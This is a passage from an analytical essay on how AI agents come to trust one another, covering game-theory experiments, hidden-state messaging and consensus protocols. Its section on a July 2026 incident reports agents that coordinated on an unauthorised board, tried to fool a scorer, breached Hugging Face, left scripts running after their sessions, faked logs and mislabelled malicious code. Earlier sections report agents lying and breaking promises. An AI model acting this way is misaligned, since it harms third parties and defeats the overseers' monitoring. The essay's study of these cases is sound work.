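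Most of the broken promises were planned. In the conditions where models broke promises most often, their private plans had described the deviation in over 90% of cases. GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma was an exception, with only 4.5% planned. The models wrote these plans when asked, so the plans may not reflect the computation behind the choice.

In some games, the models kept more of their promises in later rounds. Claude broke every promise in the first round of the diner's dilemma, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. Claude and GPT-5.2 both broke almost every promise at the start of the public goods game and fewer than a tenth by the end. But GPT-5.2 kept breaking at least 90% of its promises in the diner's dilemma, and the share it broke in the volunteer's dilemma rose from 10% to more than 30%.

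Honest announcements did not always bring cooperation. In the diner's dilemma, everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but in a group of five, each diner gains 3.8 by switching to the expensive dish alone. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they announced the expensive dish truthfully, and their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0, but they still earned 2 each, as they had from the start.

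Agents could also break their promises and still cooperate. Five Llama agents repeatedly announced that they would order the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and they earned an average of 2.99 each.

Mixed groups were worse for Llama, which tended to cooperate when the others announced that they would. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 a round, while the others each earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and the others each earned 2.62. Its losses were larger in both groups when it announced last, after reading all the other announcements, because it relied on announcements that the other agents did not treat as binding. The gap lasted all ten rounds. It was largest in the diner's dilemma and much smaller in the other games.

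### Talk that makes agents steadier

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) report results that seem to favour talk. They tested four small open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four two-player games ranging from the prisoner's dilemma to Harmony, in which cooperating is always best for both players. Pairs of agents played ten rounds, and in half of the trials each agent sent the other a one-sentence message before choosing. The study covered 19,200 pairs, with six background stories for each game.

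Lorè and colleagues found that agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages made agents significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, and less steady in five. Agents also earned 0.4 to 1.0 more points a round with messages, depending on the game, because both agents cooperated more often.

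The result is relevant to trust because an agent that changes course less often is easier to rely on. But the study did not measure whether the messages were true or whether agents kept the promises in them, so a supplier that always broke its promises would count as perfectly stable.

Much of the improvement also came from removing strange behaviour. Without messages, 91.5% of the Qwen agents changed their action after every round, even in Harmony, where they had no reason to. When the researchers held the history of play fixed, a partner's real message lowered Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 points, and unrelated text in its place lowered it by 7.4. For another model, Falcon, the two had about the same effect. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having any text in the prompt, whatever it says.

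### When talk helps

An objection to the incentive view is that people cooperate much more when they can talk, even when nothing binds them to keep their word. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) describe communication as one of the strongest aids to cooperation between people, citing Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis of earlier experiments and its 2025 successor by Jin, Spadaro and Balliet. Earlier work by social psychologists suggests that this is because group discussion leads people to make commitments, which they then honour.

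Anwar and Georgalos also ran an experiment in which 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. Without chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. One conversation before play raised this to 84%, and a conversation before every round raised it only to 85%. People almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time.

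Incentives explain part of this. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Under the study's payoffs, two players who always cooperate can each expect 150 points, while one who defects at once and faces defection from then on can expect 105. Cooperation was already in each player's interest if the other would cooperate too, and talking helped them establish that the other would.

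Talk can have the same effect between AI agents when their interests overlap. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tested groups of four agents on the Stag Hunt, in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but an agent that cooperates alone does badly. When the four agents were different models, letting each send one word raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. Each agent had a reason to tell the truth, because it would do better if the others knew what it was going to do.

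Who receives a message can also matter. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents in groups without a manager cooperated 59% of the time with no communication and 92% of the time with public messages. With only private messages, the average was 70%, and Gemini cooperated less than with no messages (31.5% against 55.5%). The paper attributes this to side deals and promises that nobody could enforce. The messages were cheap talk in every case, so these differences are evidence against the strongest form of the incentive view, in which only payoffs matter. However, even with all forms of communication, including public messages, Qwen cooperated only 62% of the time and sometimes lied while defecting.

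Communication can also be useful when some of it is deceptive. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for industrial and military resources while sharing a limited natural environment. Some agents misled others about their planned attacks, though they had not been given permission to lie. Declarations of future attacks still reduced the risk of extinction, but did not end the fighting.

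### What a channel can still change

Under the incentive view, a channel can still support more trust if it does more than carry claims. Crawford and Sobel's limit applies only when the receiver can't check a message and sending a false one carries no penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts their approach with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. If the buyer could check the supplier's stock table against the stock in the warehouse, the three-interval limit would no longer apply.

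*Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) studies an intermediate case, in which senders can use both cheap talk and a second kind of message that is harder to falsify. A detailed stock history might be such a message, since inventing months of consistent deliveries and sales takes more effort than typing "400". As the effort needed to misreport shrinks, the model approaches ordinary cheap talk. An AI agent may be able to invent a consistent history with very little effort, in which case the extra detail would be weak evidence.

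A channel could also make promises binding, which would benefit even the supplier. In the three-interval equilibrium, the typical gap (the root mean square) between the actual order and the one the supplier wants is about 54 pumps, and the buyer's gap is about 50. If the supplier could bind its agent to report the exact stock, and show the buyer that it had done so, the buyer's gap would fall to zero and the supplier's to 20. The supplier can't achieve this without such a commitment, because once it knows its stock, it gains by overstating it if the buyer will believe the report.

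## The view that agents should keep to messages people can read

The purchasing agent's employer also needs grounds for trust, because it pays for the pumps and has to answer for the order if it is mistaken or illegal. People who hold the third view can accept that richer channels help agents rely on each other, but they worry that the people responsible for the agents may lose the evidence they need to judge those agents.

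Suppose the two agents settle the order for 400 pumps by exchanging KV caches. The record of their exchange is then a large file of numbers, which the purchasing manager can't read. If the agents had used prose, the manager could read the whole exchange and, as Liu points out, use it as an audit log and to look for faults.

Supporters of this view argue that readable messages let people find errors and assign responsibility. A manager who reads "400 in stock as of 2 March" in April can see that the figure is old. The supplier could sign a hidden-state message as easily as a sentence, but the signature would only prove who sent the numbers, and a court would still have to work out what the supplier had promised.

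The last claim is that readable messages let people notice when agents act together against instructions. For example, the agents of two competing suppliers might agree to raise the price of pumps. The agreement would last longer if the agents had good grounds to trust each other, so their trust would harm the buyer.

### The message board of July 2026

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 bears on all three claims. The company was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many of them found a way to communicate on an improvised, unauthorised message board.

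Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

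Impossible tasks drew many agents to the board. In its own technical report on the incident, published the same day, OpenAI says that no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The first agent to post asked for ideas about a task it had concluded was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The agents soon worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained that way. Hundreds of agents tried to get round this check, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were hoping to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

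The board made the attack much larger. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. The next day, after agents had confirmed a way to extract data from the company's servers, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them took part.

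Agents also used the board to run projects that outlasted any one of them. An agent with little of its computing budget left passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task. The newcomer then sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. An agent normally stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't observe how the answer is scored. Some agents therefore left behind scripts that reported to the board after the agents had stopped. This put their own tasks at some risk and didn't benefit them.

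METR thinks even a very long-running agent probably could not have done some of this alone. It is less sure how much the coordination helped overall, because the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer and may have distracted one another.

The agents built some of the tools that people use to establish trust. They adopted conventions for putting work on hold and vetoing one another's plans. They began signing messages on 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name and another worried about deliberate impersonation. At least 19 agents posted public keys, and they sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

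These conventions gave the agents better reason to rely on one another, but did not help the people at OpenAI. METR searched the records and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. Some took their concerns to the board instead. One agent asked there whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had no right to use. Another vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first obeyed.

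### What investigators learned from the text

Because the agents wrote in words, METR could sort the messages by purpose, follow an assignment from one agent to the next, and match messages to their writers. To check how complete its records were, it picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its records produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. OpenAI ran all of these agents, so the tracing identified particular runs of a model. If the agents belonged to different firms, the same method could show whose agent had made a promise or passed on a stolen password.

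Investigators could also read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes for itself before it acts, which showed motives that the messages on the board alone would not have shown. METR had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and the model labeled 97 of them as wanting access to the scorer or information about it. One agent noted that the attack was outside the scope of its work, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

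The records were still hard to read. The first message ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", which METR thought would be difficult to understand without more context. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately, perhaps because they ran the same or similar models on similar tasks. Messages written in English words can therefore be much clearer to other agents than to people.

The agents also produced far too much text for people to read. Many of their records ran to millions of tokens, so METR relied on AI agents to analyse them, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The analysing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They overlooked data and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. METR noticed no lies in their analysis but could not rule them out.

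Agents had also faked part of the log in at least 96 of the records, about 7%, for example by making it show one command while a different one ran. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but a more skilful fake would have been harder to find.

The third claim, that people can notice agents acting together, also depends on someone reading the messages in time and being willing to act. An internal team at OpenAI saw activity on an earlier board around 26 May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to test agents using an improvised message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, incident-response leaders still did not know about the board or did not see why it mattered. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)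 called this a failure to act on several warnings.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which examines agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote so openly, but it is the company's own judgement about an incident it had already studied closely.

Outsiders also need access to the text. OpenAI set the dates METR could investigate, supplied the records and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that nothing else important was removed without being disclosed in the report. METR could not run the main model involved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run such models and analyse their training data after serious incidents.

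### When the text leaves out what matters

One objection to the third view is that readable text may not reflect the computation behind it. Shi and colleagues found that about half of models' explanations for breaking an assigned promise never mentioned the promise. In an experiment with hidden-state messages, readable summaries did not reveal that the internal states behind them had changed. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

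The July records are evidence on the other side. OpenAI says the models' reasoning was highly explicit about trying to deceive the scorer, and METR found that agents often acknowledged they were doing something unintended. But the agents seemed to assume the scorer would not read their reasoning. METR suggests they may have learned this in training, since OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought. If so, the reasoning was informative partly because the agents had no reason to disguise it.

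A message to somebody else is different because its writer wants to influence the reader. During the attack, one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a readable but false description, calling it temporary network diagnostics.

This objection only slightly weakens the claim about responsibility. If the supplier's agent promises 400 pumps in writing, the supplier can be liable whatever the model computed. People can still find errors that appear in the text, such as an old date. It is hardest to notice when agents act together, because agents that do so against instructions have a reason to keep it out of any text they expect people to read.

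### Pairing hidden states with words

The other objection is that prose takes a lot of computation. Liu estimates that processing a message takes the receiver about as much computation as generating it takes the sender, which roughly doubles the total. The receiver can process all the tokens in parallel, however, so most of the delay comes from generating the message.

A hybrid protocol in *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is meant to avoid this drawback by sending explanations and reasoning as hidden states, and answers, commitments and decisions as readable words. The model first produces six vectors (lists of numbers) by feeding its last hidden state back in as its next input instead of choosing a word. It then writes a short answer, and the other agents receive both the vectors and the answer.

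To teach the model to do this, Mou and colleagues also had it write a full explanation before each answer. They trained it so that its internal state just before the answer was similar whether it had produced the six vectors or the written explanation. In a second stage, pairs of agents learned to use each other's vectors.

The researchers then had groups of three agents discuss questions from eight datasets over two rounds. They compared the hybrid with two alternatives trained on the same data.

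| What the agents exchanged | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanations in prose | 58.4% | 505 | 5.5 |
| Six vectors and a short answer | 57.8% | 72 | 1.5 |
| Vectors only, with text in the final round | 56.2% | 57 | 0.7 |

Prose took almost four times as long as the hybrid but was slightly more accurate on average. The hybrid did better on questions about social situations (82.6% against 76.7% for prose) and worse on easy science questions (39.0% against 42.3%). The main experiments used a model with only a billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. Still, the results give little support to the idea that agents must give up accuracy to stay readable.

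Another hybrid, SDE, keeps the full prose and adds a record of how the model's internal state changed as it wrote. People can read as much as before, but the method saves no time. In Mou and colleagues' tests, SDE used 1,316 tokens per question and averaged 47.6% accuracy, compared with 1,248 tokens and 49.5% for ordinary prose. Neither method involved extra training.

Liu says the field has converged on a hybrid approach, in which agents use words for final answers and justifications, and hidden states for intermediate messages. HyLaT moves most of the justification into the hidden part, so a person who reads only the text learns what an agent decided but very little about why. In the pump order, the manager would see "order 400 from this supplier", but the fact that the stock figure was a month old might be somewhere in the six vectors.

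The short text still lets people assign responsibility, provided the firms agree that only the words bind them, but it doesn't show that the agents exchanged nothing else. Mou and colleagues examined which parts of the conversation the model drew on most and found that an agent's vectors in the second round drew mainly on the other agent's vectors from the first. They caution that this analysis does not establish cause, but it suggests that information passes between agents through the vectors, which people can't read. Two suppliers' agents could in principle use the vectors to discuss a price agreement while exchanging ordinary quotations in words.

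Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden part remains opaque and is very difficult to decode. The same trained model can still give its full reasoning in prose if a supervisor asks. But this would be a new explanation, and the supervisor could not check whether it matched the vectors the agents had already exchanged.

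## What reliable delivery can and cannot establish

Supporters of all three views mostly assume that messages arrive. On a real network some are lost, and a sender that gets no reply cannot tell whether its message or the reply went missing. This causes problems even between agents that have the same goals.

Suppose the 400 pumps have to be installed during a single shutdown on Friday. The buyer must stop its production line, and the supplier must send a crew to fit them. Both firms gain if both go ahead, but a firm that goes ahead alone pays for an idle line or an idle crew and gets nothing. Neither has any reason to deceive the other, so each only has to be sure enough that the other will act.

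### The two generals problem

Computer scientists call this situation the two generals problem, or coordinated attack, which Jim Gray introduced in 1978. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) describe two divisions of an army camped on separate hilltops above a valley where the enemy waits. The divisions win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost in the dark or be captured.

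General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it reaches General B. A doesn't know that it arrived, so A will not attack without an acknowledgement. B understands this, so B will not attack until A confirms that the acknowledgement arrived. Each confirmation needs its own confirmation, so neither general can ever safely attack, even though every message gets through.

The proof works by removing messages. Suppose some exchange is enough to guarantee a joint attack. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that neither general attacks alone, the other general must attack even if that message never arrives. The exchange would therefore have worked without the last message. The same argument removes the next message, and so on until none is left. But with no messages, B would never have heard of the plan, so no exchange can guarantee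 a joint attack.

A thousand confirmations would not give the two firms a guarantee either. Halpern and Moses also rule out a weaker guarantee, that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack. They add that if messages usually arrive, it is easy to design a plan under which the second general very probably attacks.

### Why joint action can require common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses write Eφ for "everyone in the group knows φ" and E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ". Common knowledge, Cφ, requires Eᵏφ for every k.

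In "Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment," Halpern and Moses prove that if a plan never lets one of two generals attack alone, any attack is common knowledge when it happens. Under such a plan, general A can infer from its own decision to attack that general B is attacking too, and B can infer the same about A. So whenever they attack, both know that both are attacking. Because both also know the plan, each knows that the other knows this, and the reasoning repeats at every level. Each message that gets through adds at most one level, so no finite exchange reaches them all.

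The difference between levels affects what people can work out, as a well-known puzzle shows. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that he or she is. Both already knew that at least one was muddy, but Alice did not know that Bob knew it, because if she were clean, he would have seen no mud. After the announcement, she can reason that if she were clean, Bob would say yes to the first question. He says no, so she says yes to the second, and Bob does too by the same reasoning. If the father had secretly told each child the same thing, neither could have worked it out.

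### The electronic mail game

Exact guarantees are a demanding standard, and firms routinely act without them. However, Rubinstein (1989) found in *The Electronic Mail Game* that the difficulty can persist even when agents only weigh probabilities.

In a version for the pump order, the shutdown is worthwhile only if the buyer has won a new contract, and there is a 50% chance that it has. If the buyer has the contract and both firms go ahead, each gains 2. In any other case, a firm that goes ahead loses 3. A firm that holds back gains and loses nothing. A firm should therefore go ahead only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the buyer has the contract and the other firm will also go ahead.

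The buyer learns first whether it has the contract. If it has the contract, the two companies' computers automatically exchange messages. The buyer's computer notifies the supplier's, the supplier's confirms receipt, the buyer's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has the same small probability e of being lost.

Silence then has two explanations. An agent's last message may have got lost, which has probability e. Or the message arrived and the reply got lost, which has probability (1 − e)e. The probability that its own message got lost is therefore

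e / (e + (1 − e)e) = 1 / (2 − e).

If an agent receives no acknowledgement of a message, either the message or the acknowledgement may have been lost. The probability that the message was lost is about 0.5025 if the network loses one message in a hundred and 0.50000000025 if it loses one in a billion. A better network makes both losses rarer in almost the same proportion, so it hardly changes how likely one is relative to the other.

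| What the agent has seen | Likelier explanation | Its probability | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier: no message | There is no contract | 0.990 | Hold back |
| Buyer: contract, no reply to its first message | First message lost, so the supplier holds back | 0.5025 | Hold back |
| Supplier: one message, no reply to its confirmation | Confirmation lost, so the buyer holds back | 0.5025 | Hold back |
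| Buyer: one confirmation, no reply to its second message | Second message lost, so the supplier holds back | 0.5025 | Hold back |

In every row after the first, the chance that the other firm goes ahead is at most 0.4975, well below 60%. Going ahead would lose about 0.5 on average, even if the other firm acted whenever the message had arrived. Each row's result depends on the row above, so the pattern continues however many confirmations the agents exchange. Even after a million confirmations, both firms would hold back, although both know that the contract exists.

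Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, showed that the result still holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players. But it depends on agents following the chain of reasoning back to its start. People seldom reason that many steps, so a manager with fifty confirmations would probably go ahead.

### How agents can coordinate anyway

The agents can do much better by sending fewer messages. Suppose they agree in advance that the buyer will send one message and expect no reply. The buyer goes ahead whenever it has the contract, and the supplier goes ahead if the message arrives. With a loss rate of one in a hundred, the buyer's expected gain is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 3, or 1.95. Because the buyer expects no reply, silence no longer lowers its confidence, and it can be 99% sure that the supplier will go ahead. More reliable delivery now helps too, because the only remaining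 risk is losing that one message.

A weaker form of common knowledge explains why this works. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces knowledge with belief of at least some probability p. A fact is common p-belief when each agent believes it with probability at least p, each believes with probability at least p that all the others do, and so on without end. When the single message arrives, the supplier is certain of the contract, the buyer is 99% sure that the supplier has the message, and both know how sure the other is. The contract is then common 0.99-belief, well above the 0.6 the firms need. In the electronic mail game, this chain of beliefs breaks because the sender of the last message is slightly less than 50% confident that it arrived.

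A third party can also inform both sides at once. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator to Rubinstein's game and finds that the players can coordinate if the loss rate is below a limit that depends on the payoffs. In the pump version, if a platform notifies each firm separately and the two notices get lost independently, that limit is 40%. Each firm that gets its notice can then assume the other probably did too.

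Even when every message arrives, uncertainty about delay can prevent agents from reaching common knowledge. In another of Halpern and Moses's examples, a message arrives either immediately or after a fixed delay, such as one second. The sender has to wait one second to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver can't tell which delay occurred, so it has to wait a second after the message arrives to be sure that the sender knows it has arrived. Each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the agents never reach it.

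A shared clock removes this problem. If a message includes the time it was sent and both agents know the maximum delay, then once that delay has passed, it is common knowledge that the message was sent. Halpern and Pass (2017) apply this idea to contracts in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol*. In their example, attorneys require signatures by 11:30, everyone knows that messages take at most five minutes, and the contract comes into force at noon. At noon, all the parties know that it is in force and that the others know too.

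Real clocks never agree exactly, and Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, practical systems cannot attain new common knowledge at all. People cannot either, because two listeners never take in a sentence at exactly the same instant. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a revised definition that applies in changing settings where traditional common knowledge does not arise. Halpern and Moses themselves answer that most joint action requires less than common knowledge. If a broadcast reaches everyone within a known interval of, say, two seconds, agents can guarantee to act within two seconds of one another. That is close enough for a Friday shutdown, but it depends on a network that always delivers within a known time.

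### When one participant lies

In all these examples, both agents follow the plan honestly. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) considers participants that may lie, or malfunction in ways that look like lying, such as sending different values to different recipients. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and anyone, including the commander, may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

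In the pump order, suppose the supplier's agent reports its stock to two of the buyer's agents, one for purchasing and one for production planning. Both need the same figure, or the purchasing agent may turn away other suppliers while the planning agent keeps the line running. The purchasing agent receives "400" from the supplier. The planning agent then tells the purchasing agent, "The supplier told me 40."

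If the supplier is honest and an attacker controls the planning agent, the purchasing agent must use 400, because that is what the supplier sent. If the supplier is lying and sent the two agents different figures, the purchasing agent sees exactly the same messages, so it must still use 400. By the same reasoning, the planning agent must use the 40 it received directly. The two honest agents therefore end up with different figures when the supplier lies. Always taking the lower figure would not help, because a compromised planning agent could then report a lower figure and make the purchasing agent abandon an honest 400.

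Adding a fourth participant solves the problem. Suppose the supplier also reports to the buyer's warehouse agent, all three recipients tell one another what they heard, and each uses the majority figure. If the supplier is honest and the planning agent is lying, the other two each have two reports of 400 and one of something else, so both use 400. If the supplier is lying and sends 400, 40 and 0, the three honest agents all have the same three figures and can agree on a number by applying the same fixed rule, such as taking the median.

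Lamport and colleagues prove that, with unsigned messages, tolerating m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 participants. If 3m were enough, three participants could tolerate one traitor by each simulating up to m of the 3m, which is impossible. Accepting approximate agreement doesn't lower the minimum. The number of messages also grows quickly, because participants have to report what others said about what others said. Their method takes 9 messages for one traitor among four participants and 156 for two among seven.

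### How signatures reduce the trust required

Digital signatures change the outcome of the three-agent case. The supplier signs its figure, and each recipient passes on the signed copy. A lying planning agent can't credibly claim the supplier told it 40, because it can't produce the supplier's signature on that figure. If the supplier signed both 400 and 40, both of the buyer's agents end up with both signed figures. They then know the supplier is lying and can apply the same rule, such as cancelling the order.

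When there may be more traitors, participants keep passing on copies of the order, each adding its own signature. If the commander is one of m traitors, only m − 1 lieutenants are traitors, so a copy signed by m lieutenants must have passed through at least one honest lieutenant, who will have made sure that all the others receive the same order. Lamport and colleagues prove that this works for any number of traitors. Among ten participants, unsigned messages can cope with at most three traitors, but with signed messages two honest lieutenants can still agree on an order when everyone else, including the commander, is a traitor.

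Signed messages are the clearest theoretical case of a digital channel reducing the trust that agents need. Without signatures, an agent has to assume that more than two-thirds of the group is honest, but signatures remove the need for any such assumption, at least when the group only has to agree on what one sender said.

Lamport's note on an earlier paper, Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, gives a different figure for signed messages, 2m + 1 participants, probably because groups often go on to vote. With signatures, honest participants can agree on one sender's value despite any number of traitors, but they need a majority for a vote to produce the honest answer.

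Signatures do not solve the two generals problem, in which messages can be lost, because Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives and that a recipient notices when one is missing. Honest agents also need a route to one another that avoids the traitors, who could refuse to pass messages on. If an attacker steals an agent's key, that agent has to count as a traitor. If all the agents run the same model, a single attack may turn many of them into traitors at once, so more copies may not add much protection.

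### What a shared log adds

Shared memory might make this message passing unnecessary. Halpern and Moses note that if several processors share a memory, and what they know depends on its contents, then anything one of them knows is common knowledge.

Using shared memory as a basis for trust requires every processor to see the same contents at the same moment. Lamport and colleagues explain that connecting all the processors to one wire does not guarantee this, because a faulty device can send a borderline signal that some read as 0 and others as 1. Even a working device can give two processors different values if they read it while its value is changing. Similarly, if one agent checks a supplier's stock table just before a large sale and another checks it just after, the first may see 400 units and the second 40.

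An append-only log avoids some of these problems because users can add entries at the end but can't alter earlier ones. A blockchain is an append-only log with no central owner. Each participant keeps its own copy, and these copies can differ for a while, particularly in the most recent entries, which may still change.

Halpern and Pass examine what such a log lets honest agents know about one another. They start from a property called consistency, which means that once an entry is more than a set number of places from the end of one honest agent's copy, it is settled, and every honest agent's copy will contain it from then on. Suppose the pump contract is settled in the buyer's copy. The supplier's copy also contains it, but perhaps too close to the end for the supplier to rely on it yet. If the supplier's copy stops growing, the supplier will never know that the contract is settled, so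 the buyer can't assume that the supplier knows.

The missing property is growth within a known time, which Halpern and Pass call Δ. Once one honest agent's copy reaches a certain length, every other honest agent's copy must be at least as long within Δ. With both properties, once the contract is settled in the buyer's copy, all honest agents will know within Δ that it is settled, and will know that the others will know within Δ, and so on. This also applies to honest agents that join later.

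If Δ is ten minutes, two firms can safely agree to sign a contract once a particular event, such as the buyer's deposit, is settled in the log. They will sign within ten minutes of each other, and within twenty minutes of the deposit first being settled in the copy of the log held by a judge who oversees the deal. Signing is still the right choice even though Halpern and Pass assume that a firm that signs alone suffers an unlimited loss.

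The firms can also put their signatures in the log and agree that the contract binds them only if both appear by a deadline. Neither is then committed by its own signature alone, and they no longer need the judge. This requires a further guarantee that an honest firm's entry will get into the log in time. Bitcoin's original protocol provides consistency and growth only with high probability, and only if, roughly, most participants are honest and adding entries is hard enough relative to the network's delays.

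Even a perfect log does not show that anyone has read it. In Halpern and Moses's standard definition, an agent knows everything that follows from the information it has received, even if it never works out those consequences. The supplier therefore counts as knowing about any contract in its copy of the log. But an agent built on a language model can act on an entry only if its software puts that entry into the text the model processes, and the buyer can't tell from the log whether this has happened.

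The supplier's agent could add a signed receipt, but software can produce one without the model processing the contract. Or the firms could agree that an entry binds both of them an hour after it is settled, whether or not anyone has read it. If the supplier's agent then overlooks the contract, that rule determines who pays, but the fitting crew still won't arrive on Friday.

### Agreement on a value and the truth of that value

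Lamport and colleagues state that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their methods only ensure that all the processors use the same value. In their terms, a supplier's agent that correctly reports a figure from a month-old database is loyal. If the database lists 400 and the warehouse holds 40, every honest agent will still agree on 400, and an append-only log will preserve that false figure just as it would a true one.

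Their remedy for an important input is to have several separate devices measure it, as a missile defence system has more than one radar, and to make sure that all the processors use the same set of readings. The buyer could compare the supplier's figure with the delivery company's count and a count from scanners at the warehouse door. If the three figures are 400, 40 and 38, the median is 40, so one stale database no longer determines the order. This fails if the delivery company and the scanner software both take their figures from the supplier's database, since all three figures would be 400.

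## Messages made of hidden states, what they carry and how they fail

The supplier's agent could send more than the figure 400. If both agents run the same model, it could send its KV cache, the keys and values it stored while processing the stock table, and the purchasing agent could continue from there. Researchers have built several systems that pass caches between agents, and report that the agents work faster and usually more accurately than when they exchange text. Later experiments examined how much of the improvement comes from the caches' contents, and how badly a corrupted cache can mislead the agent that receives it.

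### Placing one cache before another

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which every agent runs the same model. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work on a question in turn, and only the solver writes text.

The planner first processes the question and its own instructions. LatentMAS then feeds the last hidden state back in as the next input, as HyLaT does, and repeats this for up to 80 steps. Zou and colleagues call the resulting states latent thoughts.

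Hidden states differ statistically from the inputs a model normally receives, so LatentMAS adjusts them before using them as inputs. A language model has two vectors for each token, one for the token as an input and one for scoring it as a possible output. LatentMAS finds the matrix that comes closest to turning every output vector into the matching input vector, then multiplies each hidden state by it. Finding the matrix takes a single calculation and no training.

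When the planner finishes, LatentMAS copies the planner's keys and values from every layer and places them in front of the critic's own at the same layer. The critic's model uses both sets when it computes its next hidden state. The critic then adds its own latent thoughts and passes the longer cache to the refiner. Zou and colleagues call this transfer lossless because they prove that an agent produces the same output from the cache as it would if it received the previous agent's outputs, including latent thoughts, directly.

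Researchers tested LatentMAS on nine sets of questions in maths, science, medicine, common sense and programming, using five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Compared with agents that write to one another, it was up to 14.6% more accurate, produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens and ran about four times as fast. The average accuracy gain for the four-agent chain was much smaller, at 2.8%, and accuracy sometimes fell. On an easy science test, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 96.4% to 98.6%, but the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Later work has built on the method, including *SkillMem* (2026), which uses it as a base system.

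### Translating between different models

A buyer and a supplier would often run different models, and one model can't directly use another's keys and values. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes an extra network, called a fuser, that is trained to translate between them. Both models process the same question. For each layer of the receiving model, the fuser uses that layer's cache and the cache from a matching layer of the sending model to compute a correction to the receiver's cache. A trained switch at each layer determines whether to apply the correction. Training changes only the fuser, which in one setup has 478 million adjustable numbers, almost as many as the 596 million in the receiving model.

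The main tests paired a very small receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, with three different senders. The receiver's accuracy rose by 9.6 to 11.9 percentage points on average, and was 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than when the sender wrote out its analysis as text. Cache-to-Cache was 1.5 to 14 times as fast as text, but the 14-fold figure comes from a sender that often failed to follow its instructions and wrote at great length.

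Fu and colleagues also ran versions without a second model. Averaging their four tests gives the following results.

| Setup | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
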